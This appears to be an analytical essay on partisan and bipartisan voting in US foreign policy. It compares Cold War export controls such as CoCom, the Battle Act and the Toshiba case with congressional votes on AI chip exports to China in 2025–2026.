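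Kupchan and Trubowitz (2010), in *The Illusion of Liberal Internationalism's Revival*, rejected this analysis of both the votes and the polls. They argued that the partisan gap reflected a lasting change in American politics rather than one divisive president, because it had widened under Bush and persisted under Barack Obama. That was an early conclusion, since Obama had been in office for only about eighteen months.

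Later evidence doesn't fully support either side. Hurst and Wroe (2016), in *Partisan Polarization and US Foreign Policy*, studied House votes from 1970 to 2012, leaving out procedural votes but keeping amendments. The share of foreign policy votes that were partisan rose to almost three-quarters in 1995, fell below three in ten in Bush's first two years, and then fluctuated, which fits neither a steady collapse nor stability. When the president had taken a position, foreign policy was about as partisan as domestic policy, with 64 per cent of foreign policy votes and 62 per cent of domestic votes being partisan. Foreign policy looked less partisan only when the count included votes on which the president had not taken a position.

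For his SSRC essay, Jordan Tama collected 678 foreign policy votes from both chambers, held from 1991 to 2014 and highlighted in CQ Almanac, a yearly record of Congress. By his 90 per cent test, only 4 per cent were strongly polarized. Another 40 per cent fell between strongly polarized and strongly bipartisan.

The president took a clear position on 177 of the votes. Majorities of both parties supported the president on 38 per cent of these and opposed the president on 21 per cent. The parties took opposite sides on the other 41 per cent. They therefore agreed on 59 per cent of these votes, but in more than a third of those cases both opposed the president. Under Eisenhower, both parties had backed the president on around 70 per cent of the votes in Meernik's study. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that classic bipartisanship had become much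 less common while other kinds of agreement continued.

### The enlargement thesis

In 2024 Friedman turned from how often the parties agreed to what they were voting about. He identified four principles that both parties accepted under Truman and Eisenhower:

- keeping enough military strength to stop a hostile power from dominating the world's main economic regions
- defending allies against attack by other states
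- building trade networks
- working with international organizations

Friedman argues in his enlargement thesis that most Democrats and Republicans still support all four. He says disputes grew because presidents from the 1960s onwards added aims that had never had both parties' support, such as promoting human rights, replacing foreign governments and fighting climate change. He tested this by comparing votes and polls from the early Cold War with those from roughly the last fifteen years.

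| Measure | Early Cold War | About 2009–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average House vote on the military budget | 367–2 | 339–80 |
| Senate votes on the military budget | Two "no" votes in total | 85–15 on average |
| Public: raise / cut military spending | 25% / 19% | 31% / 29% |
| Public: lower / raise trade barriers | 36% / 22% | 63% / 29% |
| Public: send troops to defend Taiwan, for / against | 52% / 36% | 30% / 66% |
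| Public: United Nations doing a good / poor job | 57% / 28% | 36% / 58% |

The share of House members voting against the military budget rose from under 1 per cent to 19 per cent. Friedman considers this a minor change because the bills still pass easily and because, adjusted for inflation, the $886 billion budget approved in 2023 was about 70 per cent larger than Eisenhower's last one. Military spending fell from 9 to 3 per cent of the economy over the same period, but he argues that this share measures the burden of defence rather than its strength. His point about strength is fair, but a lighter burden is also easier to agree on.

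The early budget votes were on appropriations and the recent ones were on the much broader NDAA, so some of the extra "no" votes probably had nothing to do with the size of the military.

A more serious problem with the polls is that they average the whole public, so they could stay level while the parties moved in opposite directions. Kupchan and Trubowitz found that the gap between Republican and Democratic voters on defence spending had more than doubled after the Soviet collapse. The last two rows of the table also appear to count against Friedman. But he argues that the crises over Taiwan in the 1950s had made people unusually willing to fight, and notes that 62 per cent were willing to send troops in 2022. He attributes much of the United Nations' unpopularity to the economic and social aims it took on later.

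#### NATO and party platforms

NATO is Friedman's best example. Since 1998 the Senate has approved six rounds of expansion, which committed the United States to defending sixteen more countries. The closest recorded vote was 80 to 19, and the most recent, to admit Finland and Sweden, was 95 to 1. After Trump questioned the alliance in 2017, the Senate reaffirmed the commitment by 100 to 0 and the House by 423 to 4. In a 2023 survey, 92 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans wanted to maintain or increase the commitment, which shows agreement between the parties' voters that Friedman's public averages do not.

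Friedman also used the Manifesto Project, a database in which researchers classify every policy statement in party platforms. They marked 113 Democratic and Republican statements from 2004 to 2020 as negative about military power. Of these, 45 criticized the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while only 13 could plausibly be read as calls for a smaller military, and those were vague. Only 3 of 59 statements marked as protectionist objected to existing trade deals. Of 49 that criticized international organizations, most opposed things that Truman and Eisenhower had not supported either, such as the International Criminal Court. The only statement that criticized US alliances was a Republican demand in 2016 that allies pay more for their own defence.

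Platforms are weak evidence of what a party will do, because their drafters try to avoid offending supporters. The Republicans also wrote no new platform in 2020, so the Republican evidence effectively ends before Trump's first term.

#### How narrow was the original agreement?

Truman and Eisenhower failed to win agreement on many of their broader aims. Truman wanted an International Trade Organization with powers much like those of today's World Trade Organization, but Congress refused to approve it and he gave up in 1950. Eisenhower proposed a similar body and later withdrew the proposal. The United States did not ratify the UN convention against genocide until 1988.

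These failures are the strongest part of Friedman's argument, because the parties can't have lost an agreement they never had. He is less convincing when he decides which disputes lie outside the original agreement. In April 2024, 112 of 218 House Republicans voted against more aid to Ukraine. Friedman says this does not count as erosion because Ukraine is not a treaty ally and Truman and Eisenhower did not take responsibility for protecting Eastern Europe. But Greece and Turkey were not treaty allies in 1947 either, and helping them resist Soviet pressure was one of the first acts of containment. That precedent makes the Republican vote on Ukraine look much more like erosion.

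Friedman expects the parties to cooperate on containing China, which fits the aims of the early Cold War. He expects much less cooperation on promoting political change abroad, and gives AI regulation and climate change as examples. If he is right, limits on chip sales to China would be easier to agree on than a global system of AI rules.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026?

Before the 2024 election, Friedman warned that Trump might renounce the commitment to NATO or raise tariffs sharply if he won. He thought these were Trump's personal views and did not reflect a wider division between the parties. Events since then support this view more on NATO than on tariffs.

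#### Tariffs

In April 2025 Trump imposed a tariff of 10 per cent on most imports, with higher rates for many countries. Friedman had written that a general 10 per cent tariff would raise American tariffs above their level at the end of Eisenhower's presidency. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to end the emergency declaration behind most of the tariffs, with only four Republicans in favour. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law Trump had relied on did not authorize tariffs, and he turned to trade laws instead.

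More Republican senators would probably have opposed the tariffs if they were only Trump's personal preference. Republican voters also seem to want some protection. BriefGlance's *US Foreign Policy Consensus Crumbles Under Partisan Pressure* (2026), a summary of a polling report by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, says that 76 per cent of Republicans favour trade restrictions to protect American jobs, a position they have held since 2018. Among Democrats, 61 per cent want no restrictions, up from 34 per cent in 2024.

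Friedman had cited a 2023 survey in which 64 per cent of Republicans called trade good for the economy. Both results can be true, since people can like trade in general and still want limits on it, but the question about restrictions is closer to what the parties are fighting over. The sudden change among Democrats suggests that many of them were reacting to Trump, though the economic effects may matter too. In October 2026 the most common view among Americans was that tariffs were raising prices, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Before the Midterms* (2026).

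Trade may have been the weakest of the four principles from the start. Eisenhower had to ask Congress every year to renew his authority to negotiate tariffs, and average tariffs rose while he was president.

#### NATO, China and the military budget

Support for the alliances has lasted much better. BriefGlance reports that 74 per cent of Americans want to maintain or increase the commitment to NATO, and a record 81 per cent support using US troops to defend allies. Congress has also tried to protect NATO from the president. The defence bill passed in December 2023 forbids a president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The fiscal 2026 bill restricts cuts that would leave fewer than 76,000 US troops in Europe.

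The parties still disagree about how to treat allies. Three-quarters of Democrats think the United States should consult allies before making major decisions, but only 40 per cent of Republicans do. This closely resembles the split between power and partnership that Kupchan and Trubowitz described in 2007.

Voters are less united on China than Friedman expected. In the same Council report, 66 per cent of Republicans and 44 per cent of Democrats called China a critical threat. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reported in September that more than half of the public supported cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans.

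Foreign policy professionals are divided too. *US Foreign Policy Leaders Say America Should Take an Active Role* (Busby, Tama and Monten, 2026) found support for an active US role in the world but little agreement on whether the Trump administration's policies were working.

The House vote on the defence bill in July 2026 is a harder test of Friedman's argument that new disputes leave the old commitments alone. Almost half of the members who voted opposed the bill, compared with the recent average of 19 per cent that he gives. He could reasonably attribute the split to the war in Iran, which lay outside the original agreement, but Democrats still opposed the military budget because of a new dispute. Since the vote was not on the final text, it shows that such a dispute can weaken support for the budget, but not that the budget is in danger.

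### Which kinds of policy survive?

A policy's survival also depends on who can end it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was easy to end because Obama made it as an executive agreement and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. He lacked even a simple majority there. In September 2015, 58 senators, including four Democrats, tried to bring a resolution rejecting the deal to a vote, two short of the 60 they needed. According to *Hardball vs. Beanball*, the legal scholar David Bernstein considered the deal an "aggressive" example of constitutional hardball, the use of lawful tactics that strain the usual rules. Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 without needing a vote in Congress.

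Treaties start with more support, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, but a president may be able to leave one just as easily. The Constitution sets out no procedure for leaving a treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences on his own authority, three decades after the Senate had approved it.

The Iran deal and the North Atlantic Treaty differed in both legal form and popularity, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. The missile defence treaty helps separate the two. It began with almost unanimous support but ended after the strategic situation had changed and a president opposed it. The 2023 law on NATO is meant to prevent a similar exit by making the alliance about as hard to leave as it was to join, although it is uncertain whether the courts would enforce the law against a president.

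Signed treaties that the Senate has not approved are weaker still. Bill Clinton supported the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the International Criminal Court, but the Senate approved neither, and Bush renounced both soon after taking office. The Senate never approved SALT II either, but the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to its limits for several years because both governments found them useful. Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986.

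Statutes offer more protection, depending on how much discretion they give the president. The Russia sanctions law of 2017 requires the president to give Congress a chance to object before easing certain sanctions, though Congress may have to override a veto to block the change. Sanctions were in dispute again in 2026, when *Fewer Americans Support Providing Economic and Military Aid to Ukraine* (Smeltz 2026) found that bipartisan majorities opposed lifting them under Trump's deal on Russian diesel. Other statutes let the executive branch set the policy itself, as it does with the AI chip rules, which the Commerce Department loosened in January.

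Budgets need support year after year. Military spending has had it partly because so many congressional districts depend on the money. Foreign aid has fewer defenders of that kind at home. When Trump proposed cutting the budget for diplomacy and aid by a third in his first term, members of both parties worked together to preserve the funding, as Tama describes in his SSRC essay. In 2025 Trump's second administration shut down the US Agency for International Development, the main aid agency, and Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid that it had already approved. Almost all the votes to cancel it came from Republicans.

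## What happened to Cold War export controls when the parties disagreed?

The United States restricted trade with Communist countries throughout the Cold War, even though Democrats and Republicans often voted against each other on the restrictions. The controls survived because, for the first twenty years, hardly anyone in Congress wanted to end them. The parties disagreed about how strict the controls should be and how freely the president could make exceptions. Much of the current argument over AI chips is about the same two questions, which makes these controls the closest historical parallel.

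### The laws and the allied committee

The Export Control Act of 1949 let presidents keep the control over exports that they had used during the Second World War. The president could forbid exports, or require a licence for them, to protect national security, support foreign policy or prevent shortages at home. The Commerce Department issued the licences and rarely granted one for sales to the Soviet bloc.

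American controls would achieve little if the Soviet Union could buy the same goods in West Germany, so in 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland, according to Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*. CoCom kept lists of arms, nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws. CoCom worked by informal consensus, and critics complained that some members enforced the rules weakly, according to the encyclopedia entry *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*.

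The Battle Act of 1951, named after the Alabama Democrat Laurie Battle, used American aid to pressure allies. Under the act, Public Law 213 (1951), an official had thirty days to list the goods that countries receiving aid must not sell to the Soviet bloc. These goods included arms, atomic materials, petroleum and the most important items for making weapons. A country that knowingly allowed such sales after a further sixty days would lose all American military, economic and financial aid. The president could make an exception if ending the aid would clearly harm American security, but not for sales of arms or atomic materials. He also had to report each exception to six congressional committees.

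This threat worked only while the allies needed the aid. By 1960 Western Europe had largely recovered, and the allies had pressed successfully for shorter CoCom lists.

### How the parties voted from 1949 to 1969

In *East-West Trade and Congressional Party Voting, 1947-1970*, the political scientist Peter Geib (1972) looked for every roll call in Congress that dealt directly with trade with Communist countries and found 35, all between 1949 and 1969. Using the 50 per cent test, he classed 18 as partisan, 11 as bipartisan and 6 as neither, probably because one party split about evenly.

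Geib also labelled each side of a vote "restrictionist" if it meant less trade with Communist countries and "expansionist" if it meant more. On average, Senate Democrats took the expansionist side about two-thirds of the time and Senate Republicans about one-third. In the House, both parties mostly took the restrictionist side, Republicans about 85 per cent of the time and Democrats 66 per cent.

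These labels are relative. A senator who voted against a very strict amendment in order to pass a fairly strict bill counts as expansionist. The averages are good evidence that Republicans usually wanted tighter controls than Democrats did, but they don't show that Senate Democrats wanted free trade with the Soviet Union.

Geib's conclusion that both parties favoured restriction until 1969 depends more on what Congress debated and passed. In the debates of 1961 and 1962, for example, he found no influential group in either party trying to loosen the law substantially. Nine of the eleven bipartisan votes in his study also went in favour of restriction.

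The main exception came at the start, in 1949, when many Republicans attacked export controls as government interference in business. Carl Hinshaw, a California congressman, compared export quotas to the methods of authoritarian countries. Taft said he would support the bill "rather reluctantly", mainly because of the situation with Russia. Geib thinks the Republicans mostly wanted a short-term political advantage, but Taft had opposed many other extensions of presidential power, so his reluctance may well have been sincere.

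By 1950 most Republican senators wanted to go further than Truman. That September, Kenneth Wherry proposed tougher limits on aid to countries that traded with the Soviet bloc. The Senate rejected his proposal 39 to 28 and accepted a milder version from the House, according to the Congressional Record (1950).

#### Congress against the president

Presidents of both parties usually wanted fewer restrictions than Congress did, or at least more freedom to make exceptions. Geib found that Democrats voted closer to the president's position than Republicans did, even when Eisenhower was president. Neither party's support for the president changed much when the other party won the White House.

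Most of the bipartisan votes for restriction were therefore probably closer to anti-presidential bipartisanship than to the classic kind Truman had on the Marshall Plan. The January 2026 committee vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act was also of the anti-presidential kind.

Both parties also split by region. Republican senators from the Northeast took the restrictionist side about half the time, while the very few from the South did so 94 per cent of the time. Among Democrats, Southerners were the most restrictive and members from the Pacific states the least. Geib suggests that the Pacific states' long experience of overseas trade explains their Democrats' position, but he admits that Democrats from the Northeast, which also traded heavily, were not especially keen on freer trade.

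Roll calls probably make the parties look further apart than they were, because most of the partisan votes in the study were on amendments and Congress settled some important measures by voice vote. Geib also classifies some votes differently from one table to another, so his totals are best read as approximate.

### The Kem amendment against the Battle Act

The Senate votes of August 1951 show that the parties could oppose each other while sharing a policy. The dispute began in May, when James Kem, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed ending economic aid to any country that shipped war materials to the Communist bloc. American troops were fighting Chinese forces in Korea at the time, and some allies were still trading with the bloc.

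The Senate accepted Kem's amendment without objection. House and Senate negotiators then let the president make exceptions on the advice of the National Security Council, and both chambers approved the result unanimously, according to a U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*. Truman protested the amendment but signed the spending bill that contained it, and he asked Congress to repeal the amendment.

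*Republican Foreign Policy, 1939-1952* (Graham, 1955) recounts that the National Security Council then suspended the whole amendment for 90 days, using its power to make exceptions. Officials who ran the Marshall Plan thought the amendment was too strict for the aid programme to work. Battle's bill would replace it with a rule that gave the president more discretion, partly because some trade with the East also helped Western Europe. The House passed the bill by voice vote.

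In the Senate, Kem and Wherry said the Battle bill's purpose was "to destroy the Kem Amendment" and let the State Department interpret the rules as it liked. They tried to send the bill back to committee. When that failed, Kem offered a replacement stricter than his original amendment. The Senate rejected it and passed the Battle bill.

| Senate vote, August 1951 | Result | Republicans | Democrats |
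|---|---|---|---|
| Send the Battle bill back to committee | Failed 29–46 | 29–7 in favour | 0–39 against |
| Replace it with Kem's stricter text | Failed 27–44 | 25–8 in favour | 2–36 against |
| Pass the Battle bill | Passed 55–16 | 18–16 in favour | 37–0 in favour |

The Republican figures are Graham's, and the Democratic figures are the totals minus the Republican ones. Graham gives the final vote as 56 to 16, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Legislative History of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (1952) gives 55 rather than 56. *Trading Behind Iron Curtain*, a 1951 newspaper report in The Press, confirms that sixteen Republicans voted against the bill.

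The first two votes were about as partisan as Senate votes get. Both sides wanted to cut off aid to countries that armed the Soviet bloc, but they disagreed about how many other goods the ban should cover and who could grant exceptions. Every Democrat who voted on final passage supported the controls, though the first two votes alone might suggest that Democrats opposed them.

The final vote barely met the 50 per cent test for bipartisanship. The choice was unusual because defeating the Battle bill would have left the stricter Kem amendment in force. At least nine of the 25 Republicans who had supported Kem's replacement either voted for the Battle bill or did not vote. Those who switched may have decided that an imperfect law with the president's cooperation was better than a strict one that he kept suspending.

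Kem tried again in 1952, when the Senate added another of his amendments, this one repealing the Battle Act, to the foreign aid bill. Senate negotiators gave it up in talks with the House, and the Battle Act survived. Many years later, the GAIN AI Act also passed one chamber but was left out of the final text.

### The turn towards freer trade

Business did little to challenge the controls in the 1950s. American companies supported the embargo on China, according to the historian Kailai Huang. When several allies relaxed their own restrictions in 1957, many businesspeople asked for a review of the policy. Their request failed, partly because officials and supporters of Nationalist China resisted it, and partly because the Chinese market was too small for businesses to push hard.

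Congress tightened the law slightly in 1962. Four years later, Lyndon Johnson proposed a bill to increase trade with Eastern Europe, but opponents in Congress blocked it at an early stage. Soviet help for North Vietnam made it hard to argue for more trade at the time. But Western Europe and Japan were by then selling goods to the Soviet bloc that American companies could not sell, and support for freer trade was growing among Democrats.

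In 1969 the Senate voted for the Export Administration Act, which Geib calls the first expansionist trade law of the period. The act made it official policy to encourage peaceful trade with Communist countries, while keeping controls on goods that would help their armed forces. On the two main Senate votes, roughly 80 per cent of Democrats supported freer trade and about two-thirds of Republicans opposed it. The House had first voted simply to renew the old law, as the Nixon administration wanted, with over 95 per cent of each party in favour. It later accepted the Senate's version.

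The parties now disagreed about whether to increase trade, not just how tightly to restrict it. Geib treats this as a new kind of partisanship, and he is probably right, but the change did not threaten the core of the policy, because neither party proposed selling weapons to the Soviet Union.

#### Jackson-Vanik

Nixon soon became more interested in trade with the Soviet Union because he hoped it would support détente. In 1972 his administration negotiated an agreement that promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs. The Soviet government had just imposed a heavy tax on educated people who wanted to emigrate, many of them Jews. Henry Jackson and Charles Vanik, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, proposed denying normal tariffs and government credits to Communist countries that restricted emigration.

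Nixon and then Ford opposed the proposal, and Henry Kissinger, who managed détente for both, thought private diplomacy would get more people out. But the House adopted it by 319 to 80 in December 1973, and the Senate by 88 to 0 a year later. Both votes were strong examples of the parties uniting against a president. Supporters included liberals who cared about human rights, conservatives who disliked détente, and trade unions worried about imports.

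In January 1975 the Soviet government refused the trade agreement on these terms. Jewish emigration had already fallen, but it rose again later in the decade, so the amendment's effect is unclear. The amendment applied to Russia until 2012, long after Russia had stopped restricting emigration.

Jackson-Vanik restricted access to lower tariffs and credits rather than sales of technology, so it was not strictly an export control. It is relevant because it tied trade to how a government treated its own people. A member of Congress who wanted fewer limits on machinery sales could still vote for it.

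#### Commerce, Defense and the 1979 act

Export control laws kept passing by large margins, but the margins are weak evidence of how far senators agreed on trade with the Soviet Union. In July 1974, the Senate approved amendments to the laws by 79 to 7 (Voteview, *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 921*), but that bill was largely about shortages and rising prices at home. In May 1977, it approved a revised act by 90 to 1 (Voteview, *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 140*), but that bill strengthened protection for companies against the Arab boycott of Israel.

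Some of the most important disagreements were inside the government. The Commerce Department issued licences but also promoted exports, so it tended to worry about lost sales and slow decisions. The Defense Department had no such reason to favour a sale and usually wanted tighter controls.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 gave something to each side. The Commerce Department kept control of licensing, and officials had to consider whether a buyer could easily get the same product from another country. The Defense Department would list the technologies that mattered most to military power, with more emphasis on manufacturing knowledge and less on individual goods. The law also separated controls for national security from those that served other foreign policy aims.

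Presidents of both parties soon found the second kind hard to sustain. Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980 after it invaded Afghanistan, but farmers hated the embargo and other countries supplied much of the missing grain. Reagan was far more hostile to the Soviet Union than Carter, yet he lifted the embargo in April 1981, about three months after taking office.

Reagan had similar trouble with the allies. In 1982 he tried to stop European companies from using American technology on a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. The British, French, Italian and West German governments backed their companies, and he dropped the sanctions after five months.

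*From consensus to conflict* (Jentleson, 1984) describes a wider change in the politics of energy trade with the East. Congress, the executive branch, business and the public had once largely supported the same policy. Later, business groups fought each other and parts of the executive branch disagreed. A count of partisan votes would miss much of these divisions.

### Toshiba

In the early 1980s, Soviet agents bought advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* explains that the machines could cut smoother propellers, which made submarines quieter and harder to track. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so Toshiba Machine worked with Kongsberg, a Norwegian company, to evade them. The Christian Science Monitor put the contract's value at $17 million. Lawyers hired to investigate found that Toshiba Machine's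 most senior people had approved it.

Members of Congress were furious when the sale became public in 1987. In June the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from every part of Toshiba for two to five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987). The Reagan administration opposed the ban. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige argued that Japan should decide the punishment, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. In a September statement in the Reagan Library, the administration also argued that technology leaks went well beyond these two companies. Another government paper, released by the CIA, recommended better enforcement by Japan, Norway and the rest of CoCom as the most effective way to prevent further sales.

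American companies then began to lobby for Toshiba. Apple bought a laser printer from a Toshiba subsidiary, and IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and many others bought Toshiba parts. Toshiba had $2.6 billion of sales in the United States in 1986, only slightly more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue, so some of its American customers stood to suffer more than Toshiba. Some kept quiet about this because they did not want competitors to know how dependent they were.

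House and Senate negotiators eventually settled on much narrower penalties. They agreed to ban imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and to restrict government purchases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The Los Angeles Times' *Citing Sales to Soviets, Conferees Place Import Curbs on Toshiba* reported that Cabinet officials had warned that severe sanctions might lead Reagan to veto the whole trade bill. The penalties became law in August 1988.

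The 92-to-5 vote was a poor predictor of what Congress finally did. Senators voted soon after the news broke, before most of the affected companies had worked out what a ban would cost them. But Congress still punished both companies over the administration's objections, so the agreement had some effect.

The case also had little effect on the underlying argument, because each side could use it. A 1987 article in Multinational Monitor used the Toshiba sale to argue for reform, on the grounds that the controls were hurting American exporters while important technology still got through. It cited a National Academy of Sciences study from January of that year, which estimated that the United States was losing 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year because of export controls. People who wanted stricter controls could also cite the case by pointing to the submarines.

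### The end of CoCom

The Cold War ended before the parties settled their disagreements about export controls. In November 1993 CoCom's 17 members agreed to close it because its focus on the Soviet bloc no longer made sense, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, but its members kept using its control lists until the new arrangement was ready in 1996.

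The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods without targeting any particular country, and Russia was among its 33 founding members. The change from Cold War controls is good evidence that the allies' cooperation depended on a shared enemy, although having one did not stop the parties in Congress from arguing about details.

Congress repeatedly let the Export Administration Act of 1979 expire, and presidents kept the controls going with emergency powers. In March 2002 the House Armed Services Committee approved a replacement by 44 to 6, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 2001*, but it never became law. Congress did not pass a permanent replacement until 2018. For most of the years between, officials enforced the controls without a current statute, because neither party wanted the controls to stop but Congress could not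 agree on new rules.

### How AI chips differ

Soviet trade was never very important to the American economy. Even in the better years of the 1970s, the Soviet Union bought only around 2 per cent of American exports, and much of that was grain. China buys far more American technology than the Soviet Union did. If small potential profits were one reason businesses accepted the early Cold War controls, as Kailai Huang's account of China suggests, companies will probably resist controls on AI chips much more strongly.

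The United States has no equivalent of CoCom for China. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor substitute because it includes Russia and works by consensus. American officials therefore have to bargain separately with countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make chipmaking machines. This may matter less for the chips themselves, since American companies design most of the best ones and the United States can restrict their sale by itself. But without a body like CoCom, a president also has fewer people to persuade before loosening the rules. The Commerce Department could change the rule on Nvidia's H200 on its own, whereas removing an item from CoCom's list required the other members' agreement.

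Farmers and makers of machine tools, computers and pipeline equipment all wanted different exceptions to the Cold War controls, but no single company had as much at stake as Nvidia has in the controls on AI chips. Officials now have fewer manufacturers to watch, which should make the rules easier to enforce up to the first sale. But Nvidia is very rich and has an unusually strong reason to lobby against them.

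## How have the parties voted on AI chip exports?

Joe Biden's Commerce Department issued the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 under the 2018 export control law, and Congress never voted on them. The controls required companies to get a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making advanced chips. Donald Trump's first administration had already cut off much of the chip supply to Huawei, a Chinese technology company, so presidents of both parties had been tightening the rules for years. Most of the important votes in Congress came after Trump began to loosen the rules in 2025.

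### From Biden's rules to Trump's sales

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached limits on both its processing power and how quickly it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold chips to China that were about as powerful as its best ones but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-speed limit, which brought those chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but a lot of fast memory, so it worked well for running finished AI models. In December 2024 the department also restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China.

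A week before Biden left office in January 2025, his administration published a much broader rule that limited how many AI chips most of the world could buy. Eighteen allies and partners were exempt, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. In May, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing this "diffusion rule". The department argued that the rule would burden American firms and damage relations with dozens of countries. The withdrawal mainly affected sales to countries other than China, because the controls on China stayed in place.

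Trump made his decisions on China separately. In April 2025 his administration announced a ban on selling the H20 there, and a few months later it allowed the sales again, as Khawam recounts. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue.

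These payments raise a legal problem because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the administration collects its share as an import tariff, since the chips come from factories in Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China. Critics also question whether this tariff is legal.

The January 2026 rule implementing the H200 decision caps shipments of each chip to China at half its U.S. sales. According to Khawam, that would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, roughly twice what its own factories were expected to produce in 2026. He thinks Trump's reversals on the H20 and H200 broke with the long-standing American position that the government does not bargain over national security controls.

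### The recorded votes

Congress has responded mainly with five bills. The Senate and House vote totals below come from the U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Activity* (2025) and the Congressional Record (2026).

| Bill | What it would do | Result | How the parties divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act, as part of the Senate's fiscal 2026 defence bill | Make chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China | Senate, October 2025: passed 77–20 | Majorities of both parties in favour |
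| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to people who use controlled chips over the internet | House, January 2026: passed 369–22 | Republicans 167–22, Democrats 202–0 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips to China and let Congress block sales of slightly weaker ones | House committee, January 2026: approved 42–2, one present | Two Republicans against, one Republican present |
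| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers build in ways to detect smuggling | House committee, March 2026: approved 42–0 by its sponsor's account, by voice vote according to Bloomberg Government | No recorded opposition |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to stop selling China more of their chipmaking equipment | In the final defence bill text released on 8 December 2026 | No vote on that text by then |

#### Remote access

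The vote on the Remote Access Security Act is the best single piece of evidence because the whole House voted on a bill about a single subject. A Chinese company that can't buy a controlled chip may still be able to rent time on one in a data centre abroad. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would bring this kind of remote access under the 2018 export control law.

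No Democrat voted against it, and 88 per cent of Republicans voted for it, based on the party totals in the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026). The vote easily met the 50 per cent test for bipartisanship but narrowly missed the 90 per cent test for strong bipartisanship.

The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the bill 51 to 0, according to the office of Congressman Lawler, the bill's Republican sponsor. The 22 Republican votes against it on the floor may have had little to do with chips. Twenty of those Republicans also voted against a bill on trade with Africa a few minutes later, and several are known for opposing most bills that party leaders bring up under suspension of the rules, as they did with this one.

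#### The Senate's defence bill

The 77 to 20 Senate vote was bipartisan, although the official Senate log does not list totals by party. Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats and their allies held 47. Since only 20 senators voted no and three were absent, most of those voting in each party must have voted yes.

But that vote was on the whole defence bill. A Democratic amendment to limit military support for civilian law enforcement had failed 46 to 52 on the same day, and a senator unhappy about that could have voted against the bill while strongly supporting the GAIN AI Act.

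### How the GAIN AI Act disappeared

After the October vote, GAIN could still be dropped in negotiations with the House over the final bill. Nvidia led lobbying against it, with the White House's backing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The company argued that it was not holding chips back from American customers, so GAIN would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist.

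Negotiators left GAIN, which Nvidia opposed, out of the final text they published on 7 December 2025, although the proposal had supporters in both parties. Trump announced the H200 decision the next day.

The Senate then passed the final bill by 77 to 20, the same margin as in October. A few senators may have switched in each direction, but few seem to have based their vote on GAIN. Its supporters evidently did not want it enough to vote against a defence bill that left it out. The episode is therefore better evidence of broad support for chip controls than of strong support.

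### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act the same month. Unlike GAIN, which would have set the order in which buyers could get chips, Mast's bill would give Congress a say in whether China could buy them at all.

The version that his committee approved in January 2026 sets different rules for chips depending on how powerful they are. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to export the most powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Axios reported that this part of the bill, a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China, came from a deal between the parties.

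The H200 would face looser restrictions. The department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a sale, or 60 days during the summer recess, and Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking it. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

Congress has had this power over major arms sales since the 1970s, and that record gives a good idea of how the power would work for chips. Khawam writes that members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales and that none has stopped a sale. In 2019 both chambers voted to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

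The arms sales law has probably had more effect through an informal practice. Before formally notifying Congress of a sale, the State Department consults the relevant committees in private, and it generally waits if a committee's chair or senior minority-party member objects. A similar practice for chips might give a few members real influence, but only if the administration were willing to wait. In February 2025 the State Department went ahead with arms sales to Israel despite a hold by Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

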